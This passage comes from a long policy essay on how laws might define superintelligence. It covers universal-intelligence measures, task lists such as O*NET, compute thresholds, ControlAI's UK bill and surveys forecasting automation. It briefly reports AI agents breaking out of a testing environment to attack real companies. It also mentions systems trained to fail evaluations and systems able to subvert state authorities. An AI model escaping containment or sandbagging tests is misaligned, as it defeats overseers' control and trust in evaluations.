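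The theorem shows that including every possible task is no substitute for choosing weights. It does not show that general intelligence is impossible, because most possible patterns are noise that nobody will ever encounter. The patterns people do encounter have regularities that a system can learn, such as day following night or prices usually rising when goods become scarce. An AI company might cite the theorem in court to argue that no system can beat people at most possible tasks. The obvious reply is that the bills compare cognitive performance, and their sponsors did not intend that to include guessing random digits.

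Unequal weights solve this problem, but they don't make it possible to beat people at every task. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. For any agent, they construct an environment that gives full reward for acting as that agent would at a certain moment, and none for acting differently. For example, a task could be to do whatever a particular bus driver would do next. She would get full marks automatically, and a superintelligence could at best equal her by copying her. If "all cognitive tasks" included such tasks, no system could meet the definition.

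### The choice of reference machine

The weights in Legg and Hutter's measure depend on which machine runs the programs. In the example with three environments, chess took six bits. Suppose a different machine has the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes one bit, but pressing "up" takes five and alternating takes six. Neither agent has changed, but the chess program, which was far behind the learner, now scores 1 × 1/2, or 0.5, while the learner scores 0.8 × 1/32 + 0.6 × 1/64, or about 0.03.

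The choice of machine can greatly change the weight an environment receives. Legg and Hutter thought it would matter little because, by a standard result, changing the machine changes any environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other. But each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

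Eight years later, Leike and Hutter showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They take AIXI, built for one reference machine, and describe an environment in which its first action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. They then choose a second machine that gives this environment, say, 99% of the weight. On the second machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent with a different first action scores at least 0.99. They also prove that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some machine puts it as close as one likes to the top score.

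The change to the machine can be small. Giving one environment 99% of the weight leaves 1% for all the others, which is equivalent to adding about seven bits, less than one character of ordinary computer text, to each of their programs.

Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural, and they do not show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would reverse the ranking of two real AI systems. However, nobody has found a satisfactory way to tell natural machines from unnatural ones. One proposal was to prefer machines that other machines can imitate with short programs, but a mathematical attempt to make this work failed. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard. A statute that used the measure would have to name one, and each side's experts could recommend a machine that suited their case.

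### How much depends on the tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar 2026, preprint) extends the point from reference machines to any choice of tasks. Majumdar defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, the ability to transfer learning, and steady performance when a task changes slightly. Each condition is relative to a set of tasks, the probability of encountering each task, a measure of performance, and a budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tool use. He argues that calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies all of these.

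A drafter could also usefully specify a computing budget. A system that can solve a problem with a million dollars' worth of computing may fail with ten dollars' worth, and the bills do not specify how much computing an evaluator should allow.

Majumdar's basic argument is sound. A system that succeeds at one task and fails at another can score well or badly on average, depending on how the tasks are weighted. Opponents who may choose any weights can put all the weight on the system's worst task, which reduces its average to its score on that task. But some of Majumdar's stronger claims go beyond what his proofs support.

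One claim, that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can stop a system from being AGI, is wrong. His own theorem requires a shift larger than the share of tasks his definition allows a system to fail. If that share is 5% and the system fails none, moving 1% of the weight to tasks it fails will not disqualify it. The size of the shift needed depends on how far the system is above the threshold. Under a "most tasks" definition, a system with a coverage share of 58% loses its majority if 8% of the total weight moves from its successes to its failures. For a system at 95%, 45% of the weight would have to move.

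A related claim about robustness has a similar flaw. Majumdar argues that a system fails the robustness condition if a change to the tasks makes it do noticeably worse on any share of them, however small. That would be true only if the condition allowed no failures, but his definition allows some.

He also argues that no finite number of test tasks can settle whether a system is AGI for every possible distribution. His proof compares one distribution on which the system may never fail with another on which it fails more often than the definition permits. If it fails 10% of the time on the second, an evaluator who draws 50 tasks at random will see at least one failure more than 99% of the time, and can usually tell the two distributions apart. Sampling is unreliable for systems very near the threshold, as is any measurement with a cut-off.

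Majumdar argues that no computer program can correctly certify which systems are AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The usual proof depends on programs that might run forever, but Majumdar's systems have limited budgets. If a test allows an hour for each of 1,000 tasks, an evaluator can run the system for 1,000 hours and count the successes. Majumdar does not show that Rice's theorem applies to systems with such limits.

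Even where it does apply, the theorem rules out only a method that is right about every program. No general method can determine whether any given program will eventually stop, but programmers routinely write programs they know will stop. A court would judge one system at a time and could accept strong evidence instead of a mathematical proof.

Majumdar also calls predictions of when AGI will arrive "category errors". This criticism is fair for forecasts made without defining AGI, but not for those with a specified test, such as Khoja's forecast for the 100-point psychometric score.

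### Drawing a fair sample

Evaluators could never test a system on every task in a space this large, but they may not need to. A teacher faces a similar problem when she wants to know how a pupil would do on every possible sum, because no arithmetic test can include them all. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, treats a test's questions as a sample from a defined universe of equally suitable questions. It estimates how closely the result on the sample matches the result for the whole universe.

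Suppose evaluators draw 100 tasks at random from an agreed universe and a system reaches the required level on 58. The usual 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the true share could be below half. If they draw 400 tasks and the system reaches the level on 232, again 58%, the margin shrinks to about 5 points, and they can be fairly confident that it would reach the level on more than half of the tasks in the universe. The margin depends on the number of tasks in the sample and hardly at all on the number in the universe.

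The theory also separates different sources of error. If every grader marks every task, a simplified formula for the variance of a system's average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g},$$

where $n_t$ and $n_g$ are the numbers of tasks and graders, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance between tasks, and $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance in how strict graders are. Suppose graders typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points. With 400 tasks and one grader, the standard error is about 10 points. With 4,000 tasks and one grader it is still about 10 points, but with 400 tasks and ten graders it falls to 4. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore hire more graders before writing more tasks. Differences between graders can be large in practice, as the AI judge's lenient marking on the Remote Labor Index showed.

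Sampling works only if someone has defined the set of possible tasks well enough to draw from it at random. A computer can draw from "all short programs in this language", as Legg and Veness did, but most of the resulting tasks would be irrelevant to a ban. "All tasks of current and future human interest" would be relevant, but nobody can draw from them at random. A regulator could draw from O*NET's 18,838 tasks, but that would return to a closed list.

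A random sample is also likely to miss rare abilities. If tasks such as extortion and bringing down a government make up 0.1% of the universe of tasks, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none of them. Evaluators could deliberately include more of them, but they would first have to list the abilities they were afraid of missing.

### Rating what a task demands

Another approach is to rate tasks on several kinds of difficulty and use the ratings to predict success on untested tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) sets out a method for this and applies it to 15 language models and 63 kinds of task. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the same ratings to select small sets of test questions, describes the system as having 18 scales, including logical reasoning, spatial navigation, understanding other minds, and knowledge of the natural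 and social sciences.

The method has four steps:

1. Researchers write a detailed rubric for each scale, describing what each level of demand looks like.
2. A language model applies the rubrics to every test question. In *Scales++*, GPT-4o gives each question a rating from 0 to 5 on each scale.
3. Researchers give the questions to an AI system and see how its success rate falls as the demands rise. This gives a profile of its abilities.
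4. A statistical model learns to predict from a question's ratings whether the system will answer it correctly, including for questions it has not seen.

A simplified version with one scale at a time shows how the prediction works. Let $a$ be the system's ability on a scale, defined as the level at which it succeeds half the time, and let $d$ be the demand of a new task. One possible formula for the chance of success is

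$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(a-d)}}.$$

Suppose a system has an ability of 4 in quantitative reasoning but only 2.5 in understanding other minds. If a task needs only quantitative reasoning at level 3, the predicted chance of success is 88%. If another task needs only an understanding of other minds at level 4, as a hostage negotiation might, the chance is about 5%. Most real tasks make several demands at once, so the statistical model has to use all the ratings.

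With these scales, a drafter could refer to levels of demand without having to list tasks. A law might define superintelligence as the ability to succeed at tasks up to a certain level on every scale. If a new kind of work appeared after the law passed, evaluators could rate it with the existing rubrics. The ratings could also help interpret other legal phrases. The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Two tasks with nearly the same ratings on every scale arguably should not count as very distinct.

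The method becomes much less reliable above human level. *Scales++* says the scales do not saturate, meaning that systems should not run out of room at the top, but the ratings it uses stop at 5. This creates the same kind of ceiling as the 100-point score. A problem that takes a leading mathematician a year and one that no human could solve might both get a 5. Researchers could add levels, but they would need example tasks at each new level and a way to check the answers.

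Measuring a system's ability would also require it to fail sometimes. Its ability on a scale is the level at which its success rate falls to one half, so if it answers every question correctly, the test shows only that its ability is above the hardest question. The rater, GPT-4o, is a 2024 model with a similar limitation. It may be able to rate a proof as too hard for it, but it is unlikely to rate accurately how much too hard.

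The rubrics describe demands that people recognise, so an ability with no human counterpart might have no scale. In *Scales++*, the model rates each question from its prompt alone, which suits an exam question better than a year-long project that changes as other people react. Researchers can check a prediction about exam questions by asking new ones, but they have no comparable way to check a prediction that a system could bring down a government.

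## The view that law should not list tasks at all

Some people think a ban on superintelligence should name the danger, or a measurable quantity linked to it, without comparing AI with humans across a set of tasks. Similarly, a law against explosives does not list the buildings that a bomb could destroy.

One argument against listing tasks is that every list has gaps, whether it covers mental abilities or paid jobs. A drafter could fill a gap once somebody noticed it, but the most dangerous abilities may be ones nobody has noticed yet.

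The other argument is that breadth is the wrong thing to measure. Supporters of a ban mainly fear losing control, and a system that could seize power would be just as dangerous if it failed at most office jobs. Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. His description would fit such a system regardless of how many ordinary tasks it could do. Sanders and Casar accept part of this argument. Their bill covers systems that could disempower humanity, but it also keeps a task test.

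### A definition based on power over the state

Miotti's organisation, the campaign group ControlAI, has drafted a British bill that defines superintelligence without a task test. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". These authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

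The word "because" limits the definition to systems whose damage would come from their power over the authorities. A system that helped a terrorist design a virus could do serious damage, but it would fall outside the definition if the damage didn't come from such power. The power grid isn't on the list of authorities, so a prosecutor with evidence that a system could shut down the grid would also have to show that this would stop the government or the police from doing their work.

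Whether a system meets the definition also depends on how strong the authorities are. If the army and the police improved their computer security, a system that could have disabled them last year might no longer be able to. It would then stop counting as a superintelligence under the law, even though nobody had changed it.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel had earlier proposed a looser definition in an amendment to another bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the definition covered AI systems able to compromise national security on their own, evade human oversight and "upend international stability". A system would have to be capable of all three, and lawyers could argue at length about what counts as upending international stability. The newer definition at least names the institutions a system would have to overcome.

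Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped write the draft, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for their own bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes a nearly identical definition from his bill. Sobel argues that the government must treat the threat from superintelligence as a national security priority, which may explain why the definition covers military and intelligence work but not accounting.

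The bill has little chance of becoming law. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. The government refused, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that it was exploring narrower national security measures. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first full debate, for 13 November 2026. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that the bill would get little further, because such bills rarely pass without government support. Burnham does share the concern about control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he wants countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

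### The list in section 5

Much of the draft deals with "precursors", which are resources, skills and research that could lead to superintelligence. From the start, ministers would have to regulate only one resource, computing power, and only one kind of research, the automation of AI research. Section 5 names four skills, and a system counts as having a skill only if it can use it "independently", that is, without meaningful human direction.

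| Precursor skill | What the system can do | Lawful product that might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity attack | break into computer systems | a security firm's testing tool |
| Human manipulation | persuade people to do things that foreseeably cause serious harm | an advertising system for risky loans |
| Financial resource acquisition | obtain enough money or credit to buy services, staff or equipment | an automated trading program |
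| High-risk technology development | design or obtain weapons, or dangerous vehicles and robots | a program that designs lorries |

The examples in the last column are not ControlAI's, and a court might exclude some of them. But the draft puts people who make such products at serious risk, because anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops a superintelligence, or facilitates its development, could go to prison for life. Facilitating includes any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of the four skills. Read literally, this could cover a programmer who makes a trading program much better at earning money, even if it can do nothing else. The same maximum sentence applies to intentionally working on automated AI research, whether or not a superintelligence results.

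ControlAI left tasks out of the definition in section 3 but listed some in section 5. That list is far shorter than O*NET's, and ControlAI chose the tasks because it feared them, whereas O*NET lists tasks that people do for a living. Developers would probably pay more attention to section 5 than to section 3, because they can more easily tell whether they are improving a system's hacking than whether it could defeat the British army.

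### Computing power instead of tasks

A drafter could also regulate something that an inspector can measure without testing the system at all. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a developer trains a model. For a standard language model, it is roughly

$$T \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would need about 10^26 operations, the level above which S. 2938 treats a system as "advanced".

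The main advantage of this measure is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. Under the task definitions, a developer may not be able to tell whether building a system is a crime until after building it.

The European Union has already used compute to clarify the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which refers to "a wide range of distinct tasks". Under an indicative criterion in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions, depending on the range of tasks a model can perform. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute went into it, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

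Compute is a poor guide to what a particular system can do. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 line for the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, yet GPT-4 scored only 27 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. The bill deliberately makes the pause broader than the ban on superintelligence, but whoever sets such a line has to decide how much broader it should be. To choose between 10^24 and 10^27, they need to know roughly what models trained at each level can do, which they can only learn by testing models on tasks.

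A fixed line also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If a certain ability takes $T_0$ operations today and this rate continues, then after $t$ months it will take

$$T(t) = T_0 \times 2^{-t/8}.$$

A compute threshold meant to keep a given ability out of reach has to keep falling, because an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in two years and 1.6 × 10^24 in four. As the threshold falls, it covers smaller companies and eventually universities. By contrast, officials had to keep raising the threshold in the American controls on high-performance computers.

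According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the Sanders and Casar bill would create a new department whose head would adjust the 10^25 threshold every year. At Epoch AI's rate, the first adjustment would have to lower it to about 3.5 × 10^24. During the pause, developers also could not modify or fine-tune covered systems, which would stop them from adding abilities to an existing model with a little extra training. But a developer could still get more out of a model below the threshold by letting it work longer on each problem, because training compute doesn't include the computing a model uses after training.

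### Doubts about the category itself

Some researchers think the task definitions describe something nobody can build or recognise. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make this case against definitions of AGI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, is a co-author.

Goldfeder and colleagues begin by denying that human intelligence is general. People seem general to themselves because they can't see their own blind spots. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen is excellent by human standards, but ordinary computer programs easily beat him. They conclude that humans are specialists in the tasks that mattered for survival, with an impressive ability to learn others within a limited range.

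They then set three requirements for a definition. It must describe something possible, it must not call a limited set of tasks "general", and it must allow researchers to measure progress. They judge Legg and Hutter's measure infeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. OpenAI's phrase about economically valuable work fails the third requirement, because an evaluator would have to test a system on an ever-growing set of tasks.

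The argument about feasibility is weaker against the bills than against Legg and Hutter. It relies partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, which assumes every possible pattern is equally likely, and partly on the idea that effort spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. But "most domains" doesn't mean infinitely many, and effort spent on one task often helps with another, as learning algebra helps a student learn physics. The complaint about the word "general" doesn't affect the bills, since they can ban a system that does well on most tasks without calling it general.

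The objection about measurement is stronger, though a legislature could avoid an ever-growing set of tasks by naming a fixed release of O*NET. The definition would then be measurable but would miss kinds of work that emerged after that release.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. They prefer to measure how fast a system learns new tasks, because this avoids testing everything it can already do. Under a law based on their proposal, somebody would still have to choose the new tasks and decide which human activities are "important". If one system learned languages faster and another learned to repair engines faster, the choice of tasks could easily change which one ranked higher.

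Their point that AI doesn't need to be general to be powerful is more useful to a drafter. If they are right, a definition that requires "essentially all cognitive tasks" could leave out every dangerous system, because each one might be specialized. That is a good reason to define superintelligence by the danger a system poses instead.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AGI Is Not a Milestone* that no threshold of capability will suddenly change the world, because the effects of AI depend on how people adopt it, which takes years. They also argue that the arrival of AGI, unlike the first nuclear explosion, would not be an event that everyone could see.

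A legal threshold is still compatible with their argument. The legal alcohol limit for drivers is useful because the risk of a crash rises with the amount of alcohol, even though nothing special happens to a driver's brain at the limit. A legislature could draw a similar line for AI even if ability increases smoothly. However, officials chose alcohol limits using data from many crashes, and no comparable record links a score on "cognitive tasks" to the loss of human control.

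### Proving the danger before it happens

An obvious legal objection to defining superintelligence by its outcome is that a court may be able to apply the definition only after the harm has occurred. A system that had disabled the police would clearly meet the definition, but by then there might be no authorities left to prosecute its makers.

ControlAI's definition partly avoids this problem because it covers systems that *can* cause serious damage, so a prosecutor would not have to wait for the damage. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the system had an ability nobody had seen it use and nobody could safely test in full. Even after a realistic simulation, people could still dispute how real officers would respond.

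According to Mondaq's article, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment in the summer of 2026 and launched cyberattacks on real companies. Similar conduct in Britain would be good evidence of the first precursor skill in ControlAI's draft. It would not show that the agents met the definition of superintelligence, because breaking into a company's computers is much easier than defeating a country's armed forces. Experts for the prosecution and the defence could disagree about how much easier it is.

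Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem and solve it by looking at materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. An inspector who finds that 8 kilograms are missing need not predict which city is in danger. The threshold works because physicists understand how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much better at hacking or persuasion an AI system must become before it can neutralise a government.

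A badly chosen substitute can also miss the purpose of the law. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 to 2004 defined many of the weapons by features such as bayonet mounts, and manufacturers sold very similar rifles without those features. If a law listed a narrow set of precursor skills, an AI company might likewise remove only the skills that evaluators look for.

The objection is therefore strongest against a law that contains only an outcome definition. ControlAI's draft is less vulnerable because its precursor rules apply earlier. For instance, the government could order a developer to stop an activity if a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level, even if the developer had broken no rule. But this means the draft depends on someone testing for precursor skills.

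### Choosing the tests

ControlAI's draft leaves much of this to the Home Secretary, who could issue regulations setting evaluation methods and thresholds for the precursor skills. An improvement is "material" if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity.

Suppose a developer releases a new version of a system. It solves 95% of a set of hacking puzzles, up from 70%, but gets into a simulated office network only 45% of the time, up from 40%. Neither version can break into a well-defended power station. An expert who tested both versions on the puzzles would probably call the improvement material, while one who tested them on the power station would see no improvement. People who favour listing tasks are right that a law banning a feared ability still requires somebody to choose tasks that reveal it.

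But the choice is a different one. Under a "most tasks" definition, every task on the list affects the result because it adds to the denominator. That is why a dozen dangerous tasks added to O*NET's list would hardly change a system's coverage share. Under an outcome definition, one way of overpowering the authorities is enough. If $p_i$ is 1 when a system succeeds at dangerous task $i$ and 0 when it fails, the result is

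$$R = \max(p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n),$$

which is 1 if the system succeeds at any of them. Adding a thousand harmless office tasks to the evaluation would make no difference, because success at those tasks would not count as evidence of danger. Nobody would have to decide how much extortion matters compared with bookkeeping.

Evaluators would also have a better reason for including a task. Playing chess well clearly does not help a system disable the police, whereas nobody can say for certain whether chess counts as a "cognitive task". Before making the regulations, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament a statement of the threats they address and how a system could come to pose them, and review that statement at least every six months. Experts could still disagree about a threat, but they would be arguing about what a system might do rather than what "cognitive" means.

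If a single success is enough, one bad test can lead evaluators to classify a harmless system as dangerous. Suppose they run 100 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of wrongly indicating a dangerous ability. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Evaluators could reduce that chance by repeating every test that a system passes, but repetition wouldn't help if the task was too easy, such as breaking into a computer whose password is "password".

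Missing tests are a worse problem, because a system that fails every test may still have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test. ControlAI's draft handles this better than a closed list would, because it treats the official tests as evidence but not as conclusive. A prosecutor could point to an unexpected ability discovered some other way, but regulators who relied on the official tests would miss it until then.

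A developer could also train a system to fail the tests, as it could with any published list of tasks. To prevent this, ControlAI's draft lets inspectors test a system without the developer watching and bars the developer from keeping the detailed results. Secret tests are harder to cheat, but they also take away an honest developer's best way to find out whether its next model would be legal.

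## Where the views part: how large one task is

The bills' published wording does not specify how large one task is, and the existing lists use very different sizes. Hendrycks and colleagues divide thinking into ten domains, O*NET divides paid work into 18,838 tasks, and the Remote Labor Index counts a whole freelance project, averaging 29 hours, as one task.

Suppose a system reaches human level on 95 of 100 equally weighted tasks, so its coverage share is 95%. A second drafter finds the five failed tasks too broad and splits each into ten. The system fails all 50 parts, so it passes 95 tasks out of 145, or 65.5%. A third drafter thinks the original five overlap and merges them into one, so the system passes 95 out of 96, or 99.0%. If "essentially all" means at least 95%, the same system qualifies on the first and third lists but not on the second.

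A "most tasks" definition is harder to upset. If a system passes a share $p$ of the tasks and a drafter splits every failure into $k$ parts, its new share is

$$C(k) = \frac{p}{p + k(1-p)}.$$

With $p$ at 0.95, the share falls to exactly one half when $k$ is 19, and below one half when $k$ is 20. O*NET has about 20 tasks per occupation, so a drafter who switched from counting occupations to counting tasks would be splitting by about that much. Splitting successes raises the share instead. If the drafter divided each of the 95 successes into ten and left the five failures alone, the share would be 950 out of 955, or about 99.5%. A company that wanted to stay outside a ban would therefore ask the drafter to finely divide the tasks its system does badly.

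The example assumes that a system that fails a task also fails every part of it, which is often untrue. Suppose each failed task is a chain of ten steps, the system gets each step right 95% of the time, and evaluators require 90% reliability. The system passes every step when tested on each separately, but if its errors are independent, it completes the whole chain only 0.95^10, or about 60%, of the time. Splitting the five failed tasks into steps would then raise its share to 145 out of 145. Splitting can therefore lower the share to 65.5% or raise it to 100%, depending on why the system failed.

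### One activity at several sizes

O*NET, for example, groups tasks from several occupations under the detailed activity *Analyze operational or research data*. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a paper on the economics of automation, lists some of these tasks. Bioinformatics technicians process biological data with statistical software, astronomers work out the significance of research data, statistical assistants do calculations, and receptionists look through data to answer the public's questions. Interviewers collect and analyse data, and their single task statement includes three examples: studying old records, counting a clinic's outpatients and working as a census enumerator.

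Imagine a system that does all this better than people, except that it can't go from door to door for the census.

| Task unit | Units | Passed | Coverage share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detailed activity, if the system must pass every task in it | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| The five occupations' tasks | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| The same tasks, with the interviewers' three examples counted separately | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| The detailed activity, if passing most of its tasks is enough | 1 | 1 | 100% |

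A drafter who chose the detailed activity as the unit would also treat an astronomer's work and a receptionist's as the same task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* uses a further procedure to find the tasks within an activity that are really similar. It also labels how people carry out each task. Within this one activity, it labels the interviewers as working without AI and the other four groups as assisted by AI.

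### Two estimates of automation risk

Economists have publicly disagreed about a similar choice. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Together with machine-learning researchers, they had read O*NET's descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled an occupation automatable only if they thought computers could do all its tasks. They then trained a statistical model on these labels to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations, using nine O*NET ratings such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. If an occupation's probability was above 70%, they counted everyone in it as being at high risk.

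Three years later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the American figure at 9%. They used an OECD survey in which individual workers describe what they do, and found that people with the same job title often do different things. For example, Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only about a quarter of the clerks in the survey worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact.

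Both teams estimated the share of jobs at risk. Arntz and her colleagues took Frey and Osborne's probabilities for occupations and estimated how the risk varied with the tasks that individual workers reported. They did not rate any tasks afresh, so the usual description of the contrast, as one between rating occupations and rating tasks, is slightly misleading.

This can reduce the total, as an example with made-up figures shows. Suppose a town has 100 bookkeepers. If bookkeepers as a group have a 75% risk, all 100 are above the 70% line for high risk. But if 60 of them spend much of their time with clients and have a risk of 65%, while the other 40 have a risk of 90%, the average is still 75% and only 40 are above the line. The total could also rise, since an occupation with an average risk of 65% might include some workers above the line.

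The studies differed in other ways too. Arntz and her colleagues used a different survey, took account of workers' personal characteristics and fitted a different statistical model. Such a model can pull estimates towards the middle, which leaves fewer of them above a high cut-off. In a 2017 follow-up, they tried to isolate the effect of differences within occupations. Using their own data and method, they got 38% when they ignored those differences and 9% when they included them. By their account, then, looking inside occupations explains 29 of the 38 percentage points between the two famous figures, and the other differences between the studies explain the remaining nine.

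Later data only weakly support Frey and Osborne's ratings. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) compares them with a measure of how far each occupation has adopted AI agents, based on configurations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The coefficient was only 0.33. Technical writers and management analysts both had high adoption, but the predicted risk was high for technical writers and low for management analysts. Tire builders had a high predicted risk but low adoption. This doesn't show that the 9% figure was right, since people can adopt AI that can't replace them.

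### All tasks by 2047, all jobs by 2116

A 2023 survey of AI researchers gives cleaner evidence because the organisers randomly varied the question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report asking some respondents when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. They told both groups to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

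The dates below are the years in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance. They are not the median respondent's answers, although people often describe them that way.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from the edition that the research group AI Impacts published in September 2026 and summarises in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the two dates.

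The gap is large and in the wrong direction. According to *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong post by a former AI Impacts employee, Grace originally meant "task" to be broad enough to include a whole occupation. If so, machines that could do every task could also do every job, and the date for tasks should be no earlier than the date for jobs.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. According to Portfolio, the latest edition still calls the reason unclear and says that differences in the definitions and the framing of the questions may contribute. The two versions differed in more than one word. Only the task question asked people to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. Before answering the occupation question, people predicted the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople, AI researchers and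 a job they expected to be among the last automated. People asked the task question had first considered four tasks from a list of 39 that included folding laundry and playing Angry Birds.

The wording of the question can change these forecasts. In 2023, people who gave the probability for a fixed year put the task milestone 34 years away, while people who gave the year for a fixed probability put it 17 years away. But the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations was about four times that difference.

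Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about adoption, because "full automation of labor" sounds like something that has already happened to the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) makes the same mistake when it says that the occupation estimate requires economic deployment. Language models drafted most of the paper's text, so its mistake is only weak evidence of how people read the question.

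The LessWrong post's best guess is that respondents understood "task" more narrowly than Grace intended. They may have pictured a task as something short and well specified, and an occupation as also including vague responsibilities that nobody would call a task. Or they may have thought of tasks as mental and occupations as partly physical. To check whether the examples mattered, the post suggests seeing if people who happened to get harder tasks from the list also gave later dates for "every task".

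If the post is right, a judge who read "tasks" in S. 2938's phrase "most domains or tasks" as narrowly as the researchers did could find that a system met the definition decades before it could do most jobs. Forecasters can tolerate this ambiguity. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers to both questions into a single range, with a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A court would have to choose one meaning to decide whether a particular system meets the definition.

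### Can similarity settle the size?

The ugly duckling theorem, which the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s, counts against the idea that a drafter can avoid an arbitrary choice by treating two activities as one task whenever they are similar enough. It shows that if every possible property counts equally, any two different things have as many properties in common as any other two. An ugly duckling, like the one in the Hans Christian Andersen story that gave the theorem its name, is then as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

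In the theorem, a property is the group of things that have it. Three activities, such as arithmetic, theorem proving and comforting a child, can form eight groups, including the empty one. Arithmetic and theorem proving are together in two of these groups, the one with just the two of them and the one with all three. Arithmetic and comforting a child are also together in two. With $n$ activities there are $2^n$ groups, and every pair is together in $2^{n-2}$ of them. Counting shared properties therefore gives a drafter no more reason to merge arithmetic with theorem proving than with comforting a child.

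Most people would object that "mathematical" is a real property, while "either arithmetic or comforting a child" is a trick. Watanabe would agree that we should ignore the second. His point was that we have to decide which properties matter before we can count them. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of anyone's purposes. But his best examples, such as mass and charge, come from physics and would not help anyone decide whether drafting a contract and negotiating it are one task.

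The theorem assumes that all properties count equally, but a law's purpose gives a reason to count some more than others, so some divisions of work can be better than others. The purpose might be to protect jobs or to keep AI under human control, neither of which O*NET's designers had in mind. If the purpose is to protect jobs, it makes sense to group activities that the same person could be hired to do. If it is to keep AI under human control, it makes more sense to group activities that depend on the same dangerous ability, such as breaking into a bank's computers and breaking into a ministry's.

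### Fixing the unit in advance

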